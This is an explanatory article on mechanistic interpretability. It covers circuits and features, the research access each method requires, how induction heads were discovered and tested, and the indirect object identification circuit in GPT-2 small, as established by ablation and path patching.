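# Circuit discoveries in small open models and attribution graphs in production models

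## What a circuit is, and what access its discovery requires

A circuit is a set of a neural network's internal parts, and the connections between them, that accounts for one of the network's behaviours. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain a trained network's computation in human terms, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave the word this sense in *Zoom In* (2020), while working at OpenAI on the image classifier InceptionV1.

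Researchers turned next to language models, and their best-known results come from quite different kinds of model. They found the circuit for indirect object identification (working out which person in a sentence receives something) in GPT-2 small, whose trained parameters OpenAI published. Induction heads continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, discovered them in two-layer models that Anthropic had trained purely for study, and researchers have since found them in GPT-2 too. Anthropic's later attribution graphs, which diagram the influences behind a single output, cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose parameters only Anthropic holds.

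### From tokens to logits

All of these language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

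Each block of the model contains an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. The MLP layer works within one token position. It passes the vector through a row of neurons, each of which applies a simple non-linear function, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last block, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

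The additions matter for everything that follows. Since the final vector is a sum, a researcher can take the output of one head, multiply it by the unembedding matrix, and see which words that head pushed up or down. (A normalisation step just before the unembedding makes the result approximate.)

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head does two separable things. It settles how much to take from each earlier position, and it determines what the information taken from there adds to the current one. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head computes

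$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The first formula gives the attention pattern, where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and each position's shares add up to one. The second gives the head's output. Each head has four matrices (query, key, value and output), but they affect the result only through two products. $W_Q^T W_K$ is the QK part, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ is the OV part, which determines what it copies from there.

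Elhage and colleagues found a small defect in their one-layer research models that illustrates the split between the QK and OV parts. If a head attends to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK part can depend on both "keep" and "in", but the OV part depends only on "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" at any position that receives the information.

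The split also lets a researcher simplify the model by recording the attention patterns on one run and holding them fixed on the next. An attention-only model then becomes a linear function from tokens to logits, which is far easier to analyze. This method does not explain the fixed patterns themselves, and attribution graphs have the same limitation because they also hold attention patterns fixed.

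### Why neurons gave way to features

The neuron is sometimes a natural unit for reading an MLP layer. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular angles, but they also found one that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them in effect combines 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The problem seems worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer Anthropic research model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

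The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in its space of activity, with the directions almost at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it, for instance five features through two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones at angles to each other. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and a non-linear function can filter out the faint signals. A purely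 linear version of the network never stored extra features. The researchers said it was very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

Anthropic's researchers tried to train models whose neurons each had a single meaning, but gave up. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a calculation. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model can predict the token with certainty there but must split its prediction among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the neuron with mixed meanings, even without superposition.

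So they separated the concepts after training instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity $x$ as a weighted sum of directions,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

with a penalty that keeps most of the weights $f_i$ at zero on any given input. Each direction $d_i$ is a learned feature. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, many of which matched a concept that people could name. They also trained dictionaries as small as 512 and as large as 131,072. The number of features is thus partly the researcher's choice, and the paper leaves open whether a model is really made of features or whether they are a convenient description of it.

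### Two things called a circuit

"Circuit" now has two meanings, depending on which units a researcher picks. Olah and colleagues used it for a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it for a subgraph of the model's own components, chiefly attention heads, and noted that this definition was coarser. Much of the work on open models has also used components. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task, with heads and MLP layers as its nodes. Anthropic's recent work uses features again.

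A model's architecture fixes its components, so a researcher can list them without a second network. But a whole attention head or MLP layer plays many unrelated roles across different texts, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) points out. Features are finer and often have a readable meaning, but extracting them requires training another network. That network reproduces the original imperfectly, and a circuit drawn in its features may differ from the mechanism in the model itself.

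The two also tend to differ in scope. Wang and colleagues' circuit is a claim about a whole family of sentences, based on measurements averaged over many examples, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. Node counts are therefore a poor way to compare them.

### Ablation, patching and steering

A proposed circuit is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on its components. The three standard ways to intervene are easiest to follow with an example prompt from Tigges and colleagues: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent model continues with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small on sentences of this type. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as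 probable as the wrong one.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher runs the prompt, sets one head's output to zero, lets the later layers recompute, and measures the logit difference again. If the difference shrinks, the head was contributing to it. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a sort of constant. This is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero. They preferred to replace the head's output with its average over sentences of the same shape that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head was carrying but keeps the information that it was carrying a name.

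In patching, the replacement comes from a second prompt. The researcher changes one word so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher stores the activity from this altered run, reruns the original prompt, and inserts the stored output of a single head. If the model is now more likely to answer "John", that head was carrying information about who gave the drink. Because the two prompts are otherwise identical, the effect has few other possible explanations.

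Patching is also the usual way to test a whole circuit. Tigges and colleagues replace the activity on every connection *outside* the proposed circuit with activity from the altered prompt and check whether the model still outputs "Mary". The circuit is faithful to the extent that it does. They searched only among circuits with at most 5% of the model's connections and accepted those that kept at least 80% of its performance. A circuit that passes may still be missing parts, and they note that no definitive test for completeness has emerged.

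Steering increases or decreases the activity of a feature. Suppose a dictionary contained a feature that becomes active when a name occurs for the second time. A researcher could add that feature's direction to the model's activity at the second "John", or subtract it, and see whether the model's preference for "Mary" grows or shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues use steering to check their graphs. They perturb a feature and compare the changes in other features and in the output with the graph's predictions. The changes generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

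### What a researcher has to be able to touch

Most people who use a commercial model can only sample from it, that is, send text and receive text. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the possible next tokens. These are enough to measure the behaviour in the example above, because the difference between the two names' log-probabilities equals their logit difference. But they don't show which heads produced that difference.

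To discover a circuit, a researcher needs to read and change a model's weights and activations. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers about the access their work requires. They found interpretability to be among the most demanding areas, since it often requires both inspecting and modifying a model's internals. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify mechanistic interpretability as impossible with black-box access (queries only) or grey-box access (a limited view of the internals), but possible with white-box access to the full system. They also describe de facto white-box access, in which outsiders can run any analysis on a developer's model but cannot copy its parameters. Outsiders could therefore, in principle,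 study circuits in a model whose weights have not been released.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the outside evaluators whom companies invite to test for dangerous capabilities often get only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to use it.

Final weights do not show how a circuit formed. Studying its formation requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The standard public source is Pythia, a family of open models that *LLM Circuit Analyses* tracks from 70 million parameters upwards. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced over the first 512 training steps and then saved every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. *Pythia* (2023) also links each checkpoint to the exact data the model had seen by then. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine further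 training runs at each of five sizes, with about 7,000 checkpoints in all. Researchers can use these to check whether a structure appears in every run or only with one random starting point.

Open model families other than Pythia have fewer checkpoints from early in training, when a good deal happens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) places the change that accompanies induction heads roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Pythia has one checkpoint in that range, at step 2,000. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3 has one only about every 94 billion.

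Controlling the training run also allows experiments on how a circuit forms. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and altered the architecture of some to see whether this would shift the formation of induction heads. Cost hinders outsiders more than secrecy does here, and for small models the cost is manageable. *PolyPythias* mentions a 2021 project that trained ten models of GPT-2's design, with 600 checkpoints each.

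Developers also have variants they never release, such as versions of a model from different stages of fine-tuning or "helpful-only" versions that were not trained to refuse requests. Comparing one of these variants with the released model can show what a particular stage of training changed inside the model.

Models can be grouped by who has these kinds of access. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama or Qwen. Outsiders can read and alter everything in the finished network, but they have its training history only if the developer published it. A research model is one that a developer trained for study and did not deploy, such as Anthropic's two-layer models or the 18-layer model on which Ameisen and colleagues developed their method. The developer has every kind of access to it, and others can train something similar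 if it is small enough. A production model here means one that a developer sells or serves to users without releasing its weights, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can send Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompts that Anthropic traced and check whether the answers agree, but they cannot repeat an ablation on it.

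## Induction heads: reading weights and watching training

Anthropic's researchers worked out how induction heads operate by studying the weights of their research models. They used the training runs to argue that the same heads might account for most of what larger models learn from the text in their context. Later tests have supported the explanation of the mechanism more strongly than the claim about its importance.

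### How two heads complete "Aunt Sally"

Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and, some sentences later, the word "Aunt" comes up again. "Sally" is a good guess for the next word, and a transformer can reach it with two attention heads in different layers. (Assume that each word is one token.)

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at "Sally" then holds the vector for "Sally" plus a record that the previous token was "Aunt". The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second "Aunt", it attends to "Sally", because the record there matches the current token, and raises the logit of "Sally". When no record matches, the head attends to the first token of the text and has little effect.

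The attention formula given earlier shows where the match comes from. Write $e_{\text{Aunt}}$ and $e_{\text{Sally}}$ for the two token vectors and $M$ for the OV part of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the previous token, the stream at "Sally" is $e_{\text{Sally}} + M e_{\text{Aunt}}$. The induction head's score for attending from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" is then

$$e_{\text{Aunt}}^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K \left(e_{\text{Sally}} + M e_{\text{Aunt}}\right) = e_{\text{Aunt}}^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, e_{\text{Sally}} + e_{\text{Aunt}}^{T} \left(W_Q^{T} W_K M\right) e_{\text{Aunt}}$$

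leaving out anything that the earlier layer adds at the second "Aunt". The last term compares "Aunt" with "Aunt". If training shapes the matrix in brackets so that every token scores highly against itself, the head will work even on pairs of words that never occurred together in the training data. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's key matrix, $W_K$. Most of the work lies in choosing where to attend, which is why attribution graphs, with their fixed attention patterns, cannot explain induction.

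A one-layer model has no earlier head, so the last term disappears. The remaining term depends only on the words "Aunt" and "Sally", so it's the same whether the story said "Aunt Sally" or "Cousin Sally". One-layer models still copy a lot. In the one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, but they copied a word only to places where general statistics made it plausible. Such a head might make "Sally" more likely after "Aunt" because names often follow "Aunt", but it would do the same for every other name in the story. These models came closest to induction through a quirk of tokenization. A name like "Ralph" is often one token after a space but two tokens ("R" and "alph") without one, and some heads attended from "R" back to the whole name and predicted "alph".

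### Finding the mechanism in the weights

Elhage and colleagues studied two-layer research models with no MLP layers, so they could multiply the weight matrices into tables that map tokens directly to attention scores or logits.

The researchers first looked for pairs of heads that communicate. For each first-layer head and each second-layer head, they multiplied the matrices that information would have to pass through and compared the size of the product with what random matrices would give. In the model they analyzed, one first-layer head stood out. It attended mainly to the previous token, and its output fed into the keys of several second-layer heads.

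They then gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens, but the suspected induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier repetition.

Another check used only the weights. A matrix that copies should turn a combination of tokens into higher logits for those same tokens, so its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the directions it maps onto themselves, should be positive. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In every induction head, the eigenvalues were heavily positive both for the matrix that copies a token and for the one that matches a token with itself. The check isn't circular, because the researchers had picked these heads for composing strongly with the previous-token head, which gives no reason to expect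 positive eigenvalues. It isn't proof either, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens that it supposedly copies.

The researchers later found a bug in the code behind their composition measurements. The corrected figures show that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head description of the circuit is slightly too simple.

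In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a better estimate of how much this account leaves out. His team found the same structure in two-layer attention-only models. They replaced each head's attention scores with idealized ones and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss survived. When the previous-token head attended exactly one token back, 99% survived. When the induction head attended only to exact matches and to the first token, about 65% survived. Letting it match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. So even in a two-layer model, about a quarter of the induction head's benefit came from attention that these rules do not describe.

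### Thirty-four models in training

This method doesn't work in models with MLP layers, because weight matrices can't be multiplied through non-linear neurons. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying).

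All 34 of their models were Anthropic's own. Most were small models that the company trained for this study, with one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. Six were larger models that several Anthropic projects were based on, ranging from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training but only 14 or 15 of each large one.

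"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tries to explain in-context learning, which it defines as a model predicting later tokens better because it has more text to go on. The paper measures this by comparing the loss at the 50th token of a text with the loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

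Induction heads formed in the same window in every model with more than one layer. The overall loss curve also had its only visible bump there. One-layer models showed none of these changes. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better during the transition at finishing the recurring name "Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so an induction head would predict it again.

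These changes could still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that a model may be learning at this point to combine its layers in general, which would let induction heads and other mechanisms form at the same time. They found no scheduled change in the training settings coinciding with the window, and small models trained only on books went through the same transition, but neither finding excludes a common cause inside the model.

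### Moving the transition

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing an induction head from a finished model shows that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability. To show that the formation was the cause, researchers have to intervene in training.

Olsson and colleagues did so by making induction easier to learn. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before,

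$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

where the model learns the number $\alpha$ for each head and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The key at "Sally" now contains some of the key for "Aunt", so one head can find the match without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models should now have one, and they did. In two-layer models the jump came earlier than usual.

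This is good evidence that the jump depends on keys that carry information about the preceding token, which induction heads need. The evidence isn't quite specific to induction, though, because these mixed keys also help with any other attention pattern that depends on two neighbouring tokens. The researchers warned that larger models might have further mechanisms, or might change mechanism later in training.

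Anthropic ran the training itself, so it could train an otherwise identical model for comparison, and it trained all models on a given dataset with the same examples in the same order. It could also save a checkpoint of a small model every 50 steps, often enough to observe the transition.

The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from snapshots of the small models. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, but removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. This is probably because the score measures the difference between the losses on early and late tokens. When an ablation damages a model's ordinary predictions, there are more errors that context can help correct, so the difference can grow even as the model gets worse. The researchers had no ablations for the six larger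 models. Larger models have more heads, each ablation takes more compute, and the team tested every ablation on 10,000 examples at every snapshot.

Their own grading of the evidence reflects this gap. They asked separately whether induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and whether they contribute most of it:

| Claim by Olsson and colleagues | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
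|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, they also gave examples of induction heads that do more than literal copying. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head on random tokens but also helped to translate. In a passage that repeated the same content in English, French and German, it attended to the word in the earlier language that corresponded to the next word needed. In a list of lines such as "January bird", each labelled with a number for its type, another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. At "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish" and hardly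 to "grey bird". These hand-picked cases show only that such heads *can* do abstract matching.

The measure may be a bigger problem for the claim about large models. After the transition, the score was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which a comparison between tokens 50 and 500 leaves out. A measure that gives these two models the same score probably misses much of what people mean by in-context learning.

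### Few-shot learning in open models

Outsiders could apply the behavioural definition to any model whose activations they could read. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, soon found heads that fit it in the open-weight models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. Heads that behave the same way can still use different circuits. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, whose residual stream includes information about each token's position. In this mechanism, an earlier head at the second "Aunt" finds the first "Aunt" and copies its *position*, and the induction head then attends to the token one position later. Anthropic's models could not do this because they kept position information out of the residual stream. GPT-2 small also reuses induction heads in its circuit for indirect object identification.

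*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models, including Pythia models, and found a strong induction head in each. These heads had prefix-matching scores from 0.869 to 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head. Zeroing the top induction head in the 70-million-parameter Pythia lowered a score for completing copied sequences by 1.41. Zeroing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16, so even plain copying involves more than attention. Because copying is the task that defines induction heads, the result is weak evidence about whether they matter for anything broader.

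The broader ability most people have in mind is few-shot learning, in which a model handles a new case of a task after seeing several worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether induction heads are responsible for it in 12 open-weight models (seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models, and Llama 2 7B). The rival explanation was function-vector heads, whose output appears to encode the task. To test a head on a task such as giving a word's opposite, the researchers average its output over many prompts for that task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that the examples no longer show the task, and insert the averaged output. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

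In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score had no overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. The scores still correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector measure. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry task information. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated them without sparing any, few-shot accuracy fell more than it did with random heads, as earlier studies had reported. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

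The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the gap between tokens 50 and 500 more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with size. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from two meanings of "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues distinguished the two and chose theirs deliberately, but "most in-context learning" is easy to read as a claim about few-shot learning, which now looks wrong for larger models. Model size also matters, because the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest Pythia model. A study confined to small models could not have told them apart.

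Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in models they trained themselves. Their baseline was a conventional model with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. They compared it with a "grown" model, which they expanded from 4 layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, and a "looped" model, which runs one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the benefit of a longer text.

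The balance between the two depended on how the model gained its depth. Removing a larger share of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the baseline. The grown model's history suggests why. Its 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original 4-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. Copying layers had multiplied a mechanism that forms early. Researchers could not have found this in conventional models such as Pythia, and it means that the importance of induction heads depends partly on the training recipe.

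Yin and Steinhardt used Pythia's public checkpoints, eight from each of seven models, to follow both kinds of head through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. The induction heads appeared close to the transition that Olsson and colleagues saw, though eight checkpoints are too few to date this precisely. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time that induction heads appeared and kept rising long afterwards. Many of the eventual function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, while no head changed in the other direction.

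Induction may therefore be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that some heads later replace with a more effective one. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards this view but present it as a conjecture, and it does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They also considered whether the heads whose induction scores fall might combine induction with something else, and score lower only because their attention becomes more varied. That explanation fits less well with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have little induction behaviour. As a more direct test, they propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the development of function-vector heads. This would require new training, because Pythia's checkpoints only record training with the induction heads in place.

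## Indirect object identification: causal interventions in GPT-2 small

Anthropic's researchers could identify the induction mechanism directly from the weights because they had trained models simple enough to allow it. Wang and colleagues, at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, studied GPT-2 small, an open-weight model they had not trained. It has MLP layers and had not been simplified for study, so they relied mainly on ablation and patching. Because the weights are public, other researchers have been testing their circuit ever since.

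### The task and the proposed algorithm

Indirect object identification (IOI) means completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three steps are enough to get "Mary":

1. Find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does roughly this. They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with common first names, places and objects, and used both orders of the two names in the first clause. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. But the right name's average probability was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names, which matters for a later dispute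 about the model's accuracy.

### Path patching

When a researcher uses ordinary patching to replace one head's output, every later head receives the change and may alter its own output in response. The effect on the logits then combines the head's direct contribution with the effects of these later changes, which makes the circuit harder to trace.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It needs a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence contains nothing that would help with the task. To measure how strongly one head (the sender) directly affects a later part of the model (the receiver), the researcher does the following:

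1. Run both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, holding every head at its stored output except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. The MLP layers recompute as usual.
3. Record what now arrives at the receiver. All other heads stayed fixed, so any change must have come from the sender, either straight through the residual stream or by way of MLP layers.
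4. Run the original sentence one last time with the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

The receiver can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of particular heads. The researchers worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect it directly and then making those heads the next receivers. They averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

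### Backwards from the logits

With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference most. At the last position, these heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and the more attention they gave to a name, the more they raised its logit.

To check whether the three heads copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. This shows which words the head would promote most if it attended only to that name. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers.

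The name movers could just as easily copy "John", so something must direct them to "Mary". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". From the last position, they direct about half of their attention to the second "John".

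They might pass on the name itself, or the place where it first occurred. To tell these apart, the researchers patched in the four heads' outputs from specially altered sentences. Outputs from a sentence with the same layout but random names carry correct information only about position, and they reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Outputs from a sentence that swaps the two names in the first clause carry the right name but point to the position of "Mary". These brought the difference down to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Inverting both kinds of information gave −3.16. A simple sum approximates all six combinations the researchers tried, with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

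$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is inverted. Similarly, $t$ is 1 if the name is right, −1 if it is inverted, and 0 if it is unrelated. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. Making the start of the sentence longer made no difference, though it shifts both occurrences of "John" equally, so the heads probably convey the distance between the two occurrences rather than an absolute position.

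The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so earlier heads must move information about its position to the second "John". Four heads stood out when the S-inhibition heads' values were the receiver. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, named duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John" ("and" in the example) and depend on two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

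An induction head would usually raise the logit of "and". Here its output instead passes the S-inhibition heads the position of "John" and the information that the name is a repeat. Patching altered position information into the duplicate token and induction heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

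Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head's output comes to carry a position, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Their circuit also includes only attention heads, and they never ablated the MLP layers when testing it. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them made the model unable to do the task.

### Opponents and substitutes

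Path patching to the logits also revealed two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the right answer. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name movers help the model avoid a high loss in training when it is wrong, by making its predictions less confident.

The researchers expected the ability to collapse when they knocked out all three name movers at once, since these heads had the strongest direct effect on the answer, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that heads that had contributed little before now supplied most of the preference for "Mary". The two negative heads also reduced this preference less than before, and head 10.7 even began to increase it.

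The researchers kept the eight strongest new contributors that did not already belong to another class and called them backup name movers. The cut-off was an arbitrary 2% effect on the logit difference. Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two attended mainly to "John". The researchers suggested that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

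| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record the name "John" at the following word |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same through the record at the following word |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
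| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

These add up to 26 heads in seven classes. Three of the heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have less distinct attention patterns and act on the S-inhibition heads' keys. The abstract that Wang and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2023 gives 28 heads, also in seven classes. Its wording differs from the paper's abstract in other places too, so it is probably an earlier draft with an older count. The paper names 26 heads individually, and later studies use that number.

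### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average logit difference of either. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences. They did this separately at each position, so a head counted as part of the circuit only at the words where it has a role.

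Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. The gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that each solve the task, and it succeeds if either one works. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. The completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when they suffer the same damage. For every set $K$ of parts in the circuit,

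$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example, let $K$ be the whole circuit that the researcher found. Nothing remains of $C$, but the model still solves the task with its other circuit, and the large difference exposes the omission.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. The researchers instead removed random sets, then whole classes of heads, and finally sets that a greedy search built one part at a time to maximize the difference between the circuit and the full model. The circuit did well on the first two tests but failed the third. The worst set produced a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so removing some sets affects the circuit and the full model quite differently. The 87% matches the faithfulness percentage only by coincidence.

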